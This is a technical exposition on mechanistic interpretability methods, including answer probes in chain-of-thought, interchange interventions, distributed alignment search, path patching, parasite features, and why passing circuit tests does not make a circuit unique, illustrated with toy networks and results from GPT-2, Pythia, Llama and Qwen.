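A swap can have a large effect that depends on content, but on something other than what the hypothesis is about. This can happen with chain-of-thought reasoning, where a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers train probes to decode the final answer from hidden states partway through this text, and they often take successful decoding as a sign that the answer is already fixed at that point.

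Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) suggest in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe for a model's final answer may instead pick up the candidate the model is about to mention. While the model weighs several candidates, it writes their names, and just before each name its hidden state must contain whatever is needed to produce that name. They tested this with Qwen3.5-4B on artificial reasoning problems with several candidate answers. At the last token before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe for the next mention was right 96.6% of the time (23.4% by chance), and a probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time (18.6% by chance).

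They then took a position where the model was about to mention a candidate, B, and replaced its entire hidden state after layer 20 with the state from just before a mention of another candidate, C, in the same text.

- The next mention became C in 70.0% of 397 cases.
- With a state from a random position in the text, it became C in 8.6% of cases.
- With a state from another mention of B, the model still went on to name B in 98.2% of cases.

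The effect on the next mention clearly depended on which candidate the inserted state belonged to, but the final answer changed in 0.5% of runs with a swap, compared with 0.3% of runs without one.

If the "B" read from the hidden state were the answer the model was settling on, the swap should have pushed the eventual answer toward C, but it did not noticeably do so. The state could still contain information about the eventual answer. Both states came from the same text, which leads to one answer, so any separate code for that answer may have been the same in both. Later layers can also get information from the rest of the text through attention, and a change at one position leaves that text in place.

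Han and colleagues are also cautious because the experiment was exploratory and they did not decide in advance how small a change would count as no change. They point out that the swap could almost be expected to succeed, because the full state just before a name must contain what the later layers need to write it. They draw no conclusion from an attempt to steer the model with the probe, because it failed its own check. The pattern in the probes is also not general. With Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions, a different kind of probe decoded the final answer much better than the next mention. The task, the model and the positions differed too, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

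### Finding the code with distributed alignment search

The tests so far assume that we know where the network encodes the variable. In a trained network, a variable often lies along a direction that involves many units, so swapping individual units does not isolate it. Suppose two variables a and b are each +1 or −1, and a network stores them in two units as u1 = a + b and u2 = a − b. The base input has a = b = +1, and the source input has a = b = −1. We want to change a without changing b.

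| Swap | u1, u2 afterwards | Values of a and b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0 | +1, +1 |
| u1 | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |
| u2 | 2, 0 | +1, +1 |
| The direction (1, 1) | 0, −2 | −1, +1 |

Swapping u1 changes both variables, and swapping u2 changes neither. To change a by itself, we have to swap the component of the state along the direction (1, 1). If q is a direction of length one, the new state is

h(new) = h(base) + [(h(source) − h(base)) · q] q.

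Here q = (1, 1)/√2. The source minus the base is (−4, 0), and this difference has component −4/√2 along q. Multiplying that component by q gives (−2, −2), and adding the result to the base (2, 0) gives (0, −2).

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, the method learns an orthogonal matrix Q that rotates the hidden state, and the first k coordinates of the rotated state serve as the code for the variable. Each training step rotates the hidden states for a base input and a source input, replaces the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back. The downstream layers then compute an output. Training adjusts Q to make the answer that the hypothesis predicts more likely, while the network's weights stay fixed. If the hypothesis has several variables, each gets its own group of coordinates.

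The direction that a probe learns for reading a variable may differ from the direction that DAS learns for changing the answer, and the results of Tiwari and colleagues illustrate why. One can combine the approaches by testing a linear probe's directions with interchange interventions.

DAS can succeed when inspecting the weights fails. In earlier work, Geiger and colleagues used it on a network trained on hierarchical equality and found a rotation under which the obvious algorithm correctly describes what the network computes.

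How to interpret such a result depends on k, the number of coordinates swapped. If k equals the size of the hidden state, the swap copies the whole state, and the adding network would answer 91 instead of the predicted 39. A small k gives a more specific claim about where the code is, but may leave out part of it. Because DAS selects directions that succeed in swaps, a fair IIA must be measured on pairs that the search did not use. Even then, the search may have found a direction that works only under intervention.

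### Measuring the effect at a later component

When we swapped h2 in network B, the output stayed at +1 because the other two copies were still a majority, but the sum h1 + h2 + h3 fell from 3 to 1. Measuring the sum instead of the output would have shown that the late part uses h2. It can therefore help to name the later component that is supposed to use a code and measure the effect there.

Path patching is the standard way to do this. It tests a connection between a sender, which holds the code, and a receiver, which supposedly uses it. In the form that Geiger and colleagues describe, the experimenter does the following:

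1. Run the network on the base and the source, and record the activations.
2. Run the base again with the sender set to its source value. Hold selected other components at their base values, so that the change cannot reach the receiver through them. Record the receiver's new value.
3. Run the base once more with only the receiver set to this new value, and read the output.

The value after step 2 shows whether the receiver responds to the code. The output after step 3 shows how much of the code's effect on the answer goes through this receiver.

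For example, suppose a unit u feeds two later components, r = u and t = u, and the output is r + 2t. The value of u is +1 on the base input and −1 on the source input.

| Change | r | t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| u, through both routes | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| u, through r only | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| u, through t only | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The total effect of swapping u is −6, of which −2 goes through r and −4 through t. An ordinary interchange intervention on u would show only the total. The hypothesis that r is the component that turns u into the answer would pass that test, even though r accounts for only a third of the effect. The two effects add up to the total here because the output is a sum. In a real network, the routes can interact, so effects measured separately may not add up this way.

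### How far from the output to intervene

How much a swap can reveal depends partly on how far the swapped variable is from the output. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) swapped the output of the name mover heads and the signal they receive from the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. Little computation follows the name movers' output, but a change in the S-inhibition signal affects the answer only if the name movers respond to it as they should under the algorithm.

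The study compared a condensed circuit, a circuit that uses GPT-2's original weights, and the whole unmodified model. Circuit condensation repeatedly cuts connections and trains a small set of added weights, so that the model can do the task with fewer connections. The condensed circuit had 58 connections between components, while the circuit with the original weights needed 256 to do the task about equally well. The study ran the same swaps on all three systems, using 200 pairs of prompts in each of three runs. The table gives the share of swaps that led to the predicted answer.

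| What the experimenter swapped | Condensed circuit | Circuit with original weights | Whole unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the name movers | 99.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Signal from the S-inhibition heads | 93.0% | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| Signal from heads without a known role | 3% | 4% | 1% |

The three systems barely differ on the swap next to the output, but they differ by up to 28.5 percentage points on the swap one step earlier. The low scores for heads without a known role show that swapping arbitrary heads does not produce the predicted answer.

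Senthil Kumar warns that the circuits' sizes may affect the comparison. Cutting the larger circuit to the size of the condensed one left it at chance on the task in two of the three runs. In the third, it still got 88.5% of the task right, and swapping the S-inhibition signal succeeded in 84.5% of cases, compared with 96.5% for the condensed circuit. This narrows the gap to 12 points, but the result comes from a single run.

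The unmodified model scores lowest for the S-inhibition signal, although the algorithm originally described that model. A likely reason is that all its other connections still carry information from the base, and some of them may help the name movers choose. The condensed circuit has lost most of those connections, and training has adapted it to work without them. Its 93% is therefore evidence about the condensed circuit. In GPT-2 as it normally runs, the published algorithm predicted the answer after about two-thirds of these swaps.

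## When an intervention succeeds although the model does not use the variable

If later layers use an internal code as a hypothesis says, overwriting the complete code must change the output as predicted. A high IIA is therefore necessary for downstream use, but it is not sufficient, because a swap can also produce the predicted output through a pathway that does not play that role when the network runs normally.

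### A swap along the diagonal

Sutter and colleagues imagine an extra neuron that encodes the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. Such a neuron is enough to make the result of an interchange intervention misleading. Its value, g, is −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. A second direction, with value n, does control the verb, and the model writes a plural verb if n exceeds 0.5. If all test sentences have singular subjects, n is always 0. The state (g, n) is then (−1, 0) for "The man next to the counter" and (1, 0) for "The woman next to the counter", and the model continues both with "is".

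One absurd hypothesis is that the model writes singular verbs for masculine subjects and plural verbs for feminine ones. We use the man as the base and the woman as the source, so the hypothesis predicts "are".

| Swap | g, n afterwards | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0 | is |
| g | 1, 0 | is |
| n | −1, 0 | is |
| The direction (1, 1) | 0, 1 | are |

The source minus the base is (2, 0). The part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1), and the last swap adds that part to the base. When the source and base trade roles, the same swap gives (0, −1) and the verb stays singular, again as predicted.

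The states differ along the diagonal because they differ in g, and moving along the diagonal changes the verb because it also changes n. The swap therefore makes a difference in gender affect the verb, which does not happen in a normal run. In such a code, which Sutter and colleagues call a parasite feature, the alignment map links a direction that separates the inputs to a causally unrelated direction that changes the output.

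The problem does show up here in pairs of the same gender. Their states are identical, so the swap changes nothing and the verb stays singular. The hypothesis predicts this for two men, but it predicts "are" for two women. If all four combinations are equally common, IIA is 75%. It rises to 100% if the experimenter counts only pairs that differ in gender.

### When a parasite feature must exist

Sutter and colleagues prove that such codes exist under fairly general conditions. Their theorem concerns a hypothesized variable with two values and makes three assumptions:

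1. Along some steering direction, a large enough push one way or the other forces the output that the hypothesis assigns to one value or the other.
2. Along some discriminating direction, inputs with one value lie clearly apart from inputs with the other.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and inputs with the same value lie close enough together along the discriminating direction, relative to how far the hidden states are from the steering threshold.

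The conclusion is that some invertible linear alignment map makes every interchange intervention give the algorithm's answer. The two directions need not be related in the model.

The proof builds a map that takes the difference between source and base along the discriminating direction, multiplies it by a factor a, and adds the result along the steering direction. The factor has to be large enough for a swap between the two groups to cross the threshold, and small enough for a swap within a group not to. Suppose the groups lie at least 2m apart, while states within a group differ by at most s. Along the steering direction, suppose the threshold is t, no state lies further than M from zero, and no state lies closer than e to the threshold. Then we need

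2m × a > M + t and s × a < e.

A suitable factor exists if (M + t)/2m is less than e/s, and that inequality is the third assumption.

For swaps within a group, the proof shows only that the output does not change. The unchanged output matches the algorithm's only if the network already gives the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs, so the conclusion also depends on that premise. A network that adds correctly meets this condition, but the network in the gender example does not, which is why the swap failed for the pair of women. In their own gender experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained swaps within a gender to leave the odds of the two verb forms unchanged.

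DAS normally uses rotations, which are more restricted than linear maps. A rotation reads and writes along the same direction and cannot amplify. In the example, a difference of 2 in g moved n by 1, and no other angle would have moved it further. If the plural required n above 3, rotations would fail, but a linear map could read g alone and add twice the difference to n, which takes (−1, 0) to (1, 4). Sutter and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions on how far apart the groups lie. An alignment map that can be any invertible function will fit any algorithm, but a parasite feature does not require such a flexible map.

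### Parasite features in trained models

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the hidden state, applies a linear map to two of the new coordinates, and swaps one of those two.

They first trained the more flexible map on the gender hypothesis in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. On held-out sentences, swaps in many layers strongly shifted the model toward the predicted verb form. Rotations alone worked less consistently in Pythia, but about as well as the more flexible map in GPT-2 Medium, where both multiplied the odds of the predicted form by roughly 12 at their best layer. In Qwen2-1.5B, the factors were about 8 for rotations and 17 for the more flexible map.

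This parasite feature would not mislead anyone, because nobody would propose that gender controls verb number. The carry in two-digit addition is more troubling, because a benchmark for interpretability methods lists it as a plausible variable. Rotations had not revealed a code for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, but the more flexible map did, and swapping that code changed the tens digit as the hypothesis predicts.

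To check whether Llama needs this code, which supposedly holds its carry, Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional subspace that contains it. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% (±0.13 points). Sutter and colleagues warn that language models can compensate for ablated components, so a small drop is strong evidence that the subspace is unused but does not prove it. The drop is also slightly larger than expected from the random removals.

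Their second piece of evidence comes from plots of the two-dimensional subspace. They moved the hidden states of test prompts to points all over this plane and recorded how the output changed at each point. For comparison, they did the same with a variable that Pythia plausibly does use, the number of the subject in ordinary verb agreement. In that case, prompts lie in the region that produces the verb form matching their subject, so moving between the singular and plural groups crosses the boundary between the outputs.

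In the plots for the gender and carry codes, by contrast, the two groups of prompts are separated along one diagonal, within a region where the output is constant. The output changes only along the other diagonal. The toy example has the same geometry, since a move from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) never crosses n = 0.5.

How convincing this is depends on what "causally unrelated" means, which Sutter and colleagues do not define formally. In English grammar, gender does not affect verb number, so the term applies. But the carry does affect the tens digit, so the argument there depends on the plots and the ablation. Even if Sutter and colleagues are right about this particular code, Llama may represent the carry elsewhere or in a nonlinear form, as they point out.

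### The dispute over dormant directions

An earlier version of this problem, from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), started an argument. The paper describes a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden units (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2 × h2 + h3, which always equals x. In this example, the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 5.

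| Swap | h1, h2, h3 afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Unit h1 is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but cannot affect the output. Unit h2 is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but has the same value on all normal inputs. A swap along their diagonal uses the variation in h1 to activate h2, and the output becomes 5, as it would if we had swapped h3. The swap works for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100% and does not reveal the problem.

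Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in the IOI task. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads mainly signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this variable in the residual stream and another in an MLP layer, both between those heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP layer contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden state are disconnected.

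They measured how much a swap reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A 100% reduction means the lead is gone on average, and a larger reduction means the wrong name is ahead.

| What the experimenter swapped | Reduction of the lead | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state of the MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
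| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

For the stream, "disconnected" means only that this part does not affect where the three main name mover heads attend. The stream direction keeps most of its effect in all three versions. The direction in the MLP layer loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole layer even slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the stream direction is faithful, while the MLP direction gives only the illusion of a variable.

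Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and make several separate objections.

One argument is that a faithful code can also have a disconnected part. The inputs determine how the hidden state varies, and the later weights determine which of that variation affects the output, so there is no reason to expect all of it to do so. The example given is h3 in the toy network, which both sides regard as faithful. Only the direction (0, 2, 1) affects the output, and the part of h3 along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping only this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 fails the same test as the MLP direction.

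However, this calculation depends on whether we rescale the part (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has a length of about 0.45, to length one. If we do, as an ordinary swap along a direction requires, the output is 5 and h3 passes. But the misleading diagonal then passes too, because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects it. Either way, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. This supports Wu and colleagues' broader point, though a layer with 768 outputs gives the test more information.

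They also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any code. They add that a reduced lead can mean little, since it halves if the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components contribute to the signal, so one that removes half the lead matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

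In a further experiment, on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of prompts. One direction, for example, made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by copying from a prompt about the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction fits one pair and tests only the trivial hypothesis that the model returns the source prompt's answer. This criticism is fair for the experiment on facts, but it does not apply to the later work on addition, where the swaps succeeded on held-out sums.

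The two groups agree about the algebra and largely about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. What divides them is how to describe a case like the toy network. We can replace h1 and h2 with the rotated coordinates p = (h1 + h2)/√2 and r = (h2 − h1)/√2. The output is then

√2 × p + √2 × r + h3 = x − x + x.

In these coordinates, p contributes a copy of x, r cancels it, and swapping p alone breaks the cancellation. Wu and colleagues regard this as a legitimate second description because linear algebra has no preferred coordinates. They would treat well-supported examples in real models as discoveries about latent causal structure.

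Makelov and colleagues accept that the description is possible but find it implausible for language models. They argue that every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream probably contains such a direction, and that it would be surprising if all those layers held codes that happen to cancel. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction is weak evidence of what the layer learned.

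Their side has the better argument about downstream use, because claims about use concern normal runs, where p and r always cancel. In those runs, we could set both to zero without changing any output. Wu and colleagues are right that p predicts how the network responds to the swap, but this is a narrower claim than one about downstream use.

### Hidden states outside the normal range

The diagonal swap in the gender example produced the state (0, 1), which no normal sentence produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how common such states are and when they matter.

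Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between normal states will eventually produce a state outside the normal range, for almost any shape of that range except a box aligned with the coordinates. For example, suppose the normal states fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 from zero and so outside the disc. The researchers also measured the effect with three common methods, including a version of DAS that learns how many coordinates to swap. In each case, the altered states differed from the normal ones by more than normal states differ from one another.

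A swap that produces activations unlike those in normal runs need not invalidate an experiment. Suppose the swap adds an extra shift v to the activation h, and W is the next layer's weight matrix. If Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the shift has no effect on what follows. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless. It becomes pernicious if it activates pathways that are inactive in normal runs. Those pathways may produce the predicted output for the wrong reason, or change behavior that the experiment does not measure.

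Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A shift that does not change the final output may still change an intermediate layer, so it can undermine a claim about that layer without affecting a claim about the output. The swaps in network B also created states that no input produces, yet they gave correct information about the late part of the network.

Grant and colleagues offer a first step toward a remedy, a training penalty that keeps altered states closer to normal ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the divergence between the two without making the swaps less accurate.

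This remedy can fail to exclude a parasite feature, because swapping the feature may produce normal states. Suppose plural subjects have n = 1, so that "The women next to the counter" gives (1, 1). A linear map can read the difference in g and add half of it to n. The swap from the woman sentence into the man sentence then takes (−1, 0) to (−1, 0) + (2, 1) = (1, 1), which is the state for "The women". This state is unusual only in that it came from a sentence about one man.

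### Checks and their blind spots

Testing on pairs that the search did not use can expose directions like those found for single facts. It does not expose parasite features, which generalized to held-out inputs in Pythia and Llama. The test set should also include pairs that share the same value of the variable, since an intervention can fail on these even when it succeeds on pairs with different values.

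A useful control is to train the same kind of map to produce an effect that the model could not plausibly implement. Sutter and colleagues trained maps so that swapping the carry would change the answer by a target amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. With a target of 3, inserting the carry from 27 + 64 into 18 + 11 should change the answer from 29 to 32. For every target, at least 96.6% of the swaps worked. Another control used the difference between food and entertainment words to change whether Llama called a review positive or negative, and swaps raised the probability of the target label relative to the other about 37-fold. When absurd effects are this easy to produce, producing a plausible one is weak evidence that the model uses the variable. But these controls measure how flexible the map is, and they don't rule out that the model also has a faithful code for the carry.

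One can also swap a larger part of the state that includes the code. In the gender example, swapping both g and n gives (1, 0), and the verb stays singular. Swapping the whole MLP layer in GPT-2 also removed the apparent effect. However, a larger swap may also change other variables, and it shows no effect when the swapped part contains two real codes whose effects cancel.

Removing the disconnected part of a direction works best where it is clear from the next weights that this part can have no effect, as in an MLP layer. It misses parasite features whose discriminating direction is used elsewhere. For example, a model may need the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she" later in the sentence. Gender is then not disconnected, although it still has nothing to do with the verb.

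Ablating the code tests whether the model needs it for the task. Redundancy, like compensation, can make the result misleading, as it does for h2 in network B. The test also cannot be applied to a behavior that the model never shows, which is why Sutter and colleagues could not use it on the gender hypothesis.

The most informative check is to identify which components write the variable's encoding and which respond to it in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues did this for their direction in the residual stream. They found that the S-inhibition heads write to it, and that it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. Identical directions would score 1, and random ones about 0.03. This check requires a good prior account of the circuit, which existed for IOI but rarely exists for a new behavior.

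Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that later layers receive from earlier ones at a given position passes through it. This guards against codes in an MLP layer that the model bypasses, but not against parasite features, which Sutter and colleagues found in the residual stream.

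## Why passing a test does not make a circuit unique

In network B, which outputs sign(h1 + h2 + h3), h2 passes as a circuit when it runs alone, and the later layers use it in normal runs. But the same is true of h1 and h3, so it would be wrong to call h2 "the circuit" for this behavior.

### A class, a test and a rule for sameness

We can call a circuit unique only relative to three choices:

1. A class of candidates, such as all sets of attention heads in GPT-2 small.
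2. A test, including its inputs, its kind of ablation and its pass mark.
3. A rule for when two candidates count as the same.

A circuit c is then unique if

c passes, and every candidate d that passes is equivalent to c.

Testing c can establish only the first half, because the second half rules out every rival.

With three units, we can test every candidate circuit. The candidates are the seven non-empty sets of units, and two count as the same only if they contain the same units. The table shows how many candidates pass each of three tests.

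| Test | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Set the other units to zero. The output must stay correct. | 4 | 7 |
| Give the other units their values from another input. The output must still follow the circuit's own input. | 4 | 4 |
| Set the circuit itself to zero. The output must no longer be correct. | 4 | 1 |

Network A computes its output from h1, so the four sets that contain h1 pass every test. In network B, every set passes when the units outside it are set to zero, because a single copy of s then determines the sign. Each of the three units is therefore a perfect circuit on its own. When the other units have values from another input, they can outweigh a single unit, so only the three pairs and the full set pass. When we disable the circuit itself, any remaining copy of s is enough to preserve the output, so only the full set passes. The number of circuits in network B therefore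 depends on the test.

### Rivals that can all be true

Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the same evidence fits several theories. For example, Newton's mechanics predicts the same observations whether the universe is at rest or moves at a constant velocity. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a similar problem with circuits, where different ways of analyzing the same behavior produce different circuits. It calls this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, and describes it as perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

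The comparison with physics has limits. Rival theories contradict each other, but "h1 suffices" and "h2 suffices" are both true of network B. They would conflict only if each included the claim that no other circuit suffices. Experimenters also have more control over a network than over the universe. They can distinguish network A from network B by swapping h1, though not by observing normal runs.

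Physicists can also treat the two versions of Newton's universe as one theory, since no observation could ever distinguish them. In a claim about circuits, the rule for sameness determines which circuits can be treated as one.

### Four questions with separate answers

A claim of uniqueness may concern any of four questions, and the answer to one need not settle the others.

- Which components do the work? Under zero ablation, seven sets of units pass in network B.
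- Which algorithm do they carry out? Suppose a network computes XOR with one unit p for "at least one input is true" and another unit q for "both are true", and outputs p − q. We could also say that the network counts the true inputs and checks whether the count is one. The pair (p, q) is (0, 0), (1, 0) or (1, 1) for counts of 0, 1 and 2, so both algorithms fit the same two units.
- Which subspace holds the variable? In network B, swapping h1 and h2 has the same effect on the output as swapping h2 and h3.
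- Would another training run give the same result? Networks A and B could come from two runs on the same task. The smallest circuit would be unique in A and have two rivals in B.

### Copies

Redundancy is the simplest reason that several circuits can pass the same test. If a network adds up n copies of s instead of three, every non-empty set of copies passes under zero ablation, so 2ⁿ − 1 circuits pass. With 20 copies, that is 1,048,575 circuits, including 20 single-copy circuits that have no units in common.

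In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of redundancy from backup components, such as the backup name mover heads in the IOI circuit. They found several circuits with little overlap for the same task in GPT-2, and argue that all of them are present and active in normal runs. All three units in network B are clearly active in normal runs. But running a GPT-2 circuit alone can't establish that it is normally active, because doing so ablates everything outside the circuit, and such ablation activates backup components.

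### Different components with the same total

Different circuits can pass the same test even when no component duplicates another. Suppose four components contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to a score, and the model answers correctly if the score is at least 5. The sets {4, 1} and {3, 2} each score exactly 5, so they are two separate circuits for the same answer. In total, 9 of the 15 non-empty sets pass. This is possible because the intact model scores 10, which is more than it needs. If the answer required all 10 points, only the full set would pass.

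The residual stream of a transformer is also a sum, and Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for it, their Theorem A.4. In the theorem, a connection is one of the terms that an attention head or MLP layer adds to the stream, and a circuit is a set of connections that we keep. The theorem has four premises:

1. Removing a connection sets its term to zero, and the model has no normalization layers.
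2. On every prompt, the full model's highest logit leads the next one by at least γ, and a circuit's logits differ from the full model's by at most δ, where δ is less than γ/2.
3. The effects of the kept connections on the logits add up, apart from a small error.
4. There are two sets of connections with little overlap whose total effects on the logits differ by at most δ on every prompt.

The highest logit can fall by at most δ and any other can rise by at most δ, so it still leads by at least γ − 2δ, which is positive. Both sets are therefore circuits with the same accuracy as the full model.

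The fourth premise provides rival circuits, but it doesn't make them faithful. In the example with points, {4, 1} and {3, 2} would still have equal totals if the answer required 8 points, but both would fail. The second premise is needed to keep each circuit close to the full model. The third premise is also demanding, because linear approximations are most reliable for small changes, and producing a sparse circuit means removing nearly all connections.

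Chen and colleagues support the fourth premise with a counting argument. They divide the space of possible total effects into cells of width δ. If there are many more circuits of a given size than cells, some cell must contain many circuits, and two of these must have little overlap. But the number of cells grows exponentially with D, the number of prompts times the number of logits we compare. Even with two cells per dimension, there are 2^D cells.

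In the theorem, GPT-2 small has 12 × (12 + 1) = 156 connections, so it has at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. The argument therefore cannot guarantee a match once D reaches 156, which takes only 78 prompts if we compare the logits of two names. The experiments divide the model into about 32,500 connections, which raises this limit but does not remove it. Matches may well exist on larger test sets, since a connection probably has similar effects on similar prompts, but counting circuits alone does not prove this.

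### Freedom of the alignment map

Rivals can also come from the alignment map, which specifies which part of the hidden state stands for which variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if this map may be any invertible function. They prove that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it, with an IIA of 100%, under five assumptions:

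1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

Such a map can work like a lookup table. Each input has its own hidden state, so the map can recover the input from the state. Each output has a state that produces it, so the map can turn the result of any swap into a state that gives the predicted answer. The map itself then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

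The proof shows only that such a map exists, so the paper also reports attempts to train one. It compares three kinds of map: a selection of individual units, a rotation of the hidden state, and an invertible neural network. In a small network trained on hierarchical equality, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with rotations dropped sharply in the third layer, which seems to show where the network keeps its variables. With invertible networks, IIA was close to its maximum in all layers, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. However, for one algorithm, which first copies the first input, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the invertible networks were too small for this algorithm.

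They also tested untrained networks with random weights. With the most flexible map, IIA for hierarchical equality still exceeded 80%. For the IOI task, they used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and looked for a variable that records the order in which the two names recur. The maps reached 100% IIA in the untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover these models, because they cannot do the task and so violate its fifth assumption. It is hard to see how anyone could infer such a model's algorithm from this match.

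The maps did fail one check, as IIA was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. Testing on new names would therefore have exposed these maps, but not the parasite features in Pythia and Llama.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, and there is evidence that such variables exist. If we allow any map, every algorithm fits. Between these extremes, we have to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of rotations rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance. This gives some intuitive support to linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Rotations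 also sometimes scored higher than the model, as if they had learned part of the task.

### Tested inputs and replacement values

Every test covers a limited set of inputs, and two candidate circuits that agree on all of them may differ on an untested one. A rule that takes ten bits and returns true or false has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. If we test 1,000 of them, 24 remain, and 2²⁴ rules, almost 17 million, agree with all our results. Few of these would correspond to anything in a real network, so the number of serious candidates is smaller, but we cannot determine how much smaller from testing alone.

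*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) distinguishes local circuits, which match the network on a finite set of known inputs, from global circuits, which match it on all possible inputs. Most experiments study local circuits. A pass mark below 100% lets more circuits pass, because two circuits can each match the network on 95% of the inputs and fail on different ones.

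The replacement values also affect which candidates pass, as the table for network B showed, and no choice of values is neutral. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero tests whether the circuit can produce the answer when nothing else contributes. Chen and colleagues call a circuit that still works under this condition a "sheaf". If the values come from another input instead, the circuit has to produce the answer while other components push the output toward a different one. One study can therefore find rival circuits that would fail the test in another study with different replacement values, even if neither study contains an error.

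### The cost of looking for rivals

Testing one circuit takes one run for each input, but ruling out alternatives may require testing every circuit in the class. The published IOI circuit has 26 attention heads, and GPT-2 small has about 3 × 10²⁸ possible sets of 26 heads.

Adolfi and colleagues studied how far a search for circuits in MLPs can avoid testing candidates one by one. In one of their problems, the search is given a network, a single input and a number u. It must find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output on that input, or report that none exists. They prove that many variants of this problem are NP-hard, so no method can solve all cases in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The difficulty remains for shallow networks, and many of the problems are also hard to solve approximately.

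These proofs concern the worst case. Trained networks could be easier to search, although Adolfi and colleagues think existing experiments suggest otherwise. They also identify easier problems, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit works alone and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it, but it may also contain neurons that contribute nothing. An engineer who wants to disable the circuit may need only that neuron, but finding it does not rule out other circuits.

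Practical search methods take shortcuts and stop once they find one good circuit. If such a method finds no rival circuit, that is only weak evidence that the circuit is unique, unless someone has shown that the method finds rivals where they are known to exist.

### Choosing the smallest circuit

Accepting only the smallest circuit that passes can reduce the number of candidates. In network A, this leaves only {h1}. In network B, three single units tie for smallest, and in the example with a pass mark of 5 points, four pairs tie.

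If the pass mark is 7, {4, 3} is the only pair that passes, so the smallest circuit is unique. But {4, 2, 1} also scores 7, and it fails if we remove any of its members. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit "minimal" if no part of it would pass alone, and "minimum" if it is the smallest circuit in the whole network. So {4, 3} and {4, 2, 1} are both minimal, but only {4, 3} is minimum.

A search that removes one component at a time can end with either circuit. If it starts by removing the component worth 3, the score drops from 10 to 7, and it can't remove anything else. Chen and colleagues found that a popular search method of this type returns different circuits depending on the order in which it considers a layer's attention heads.

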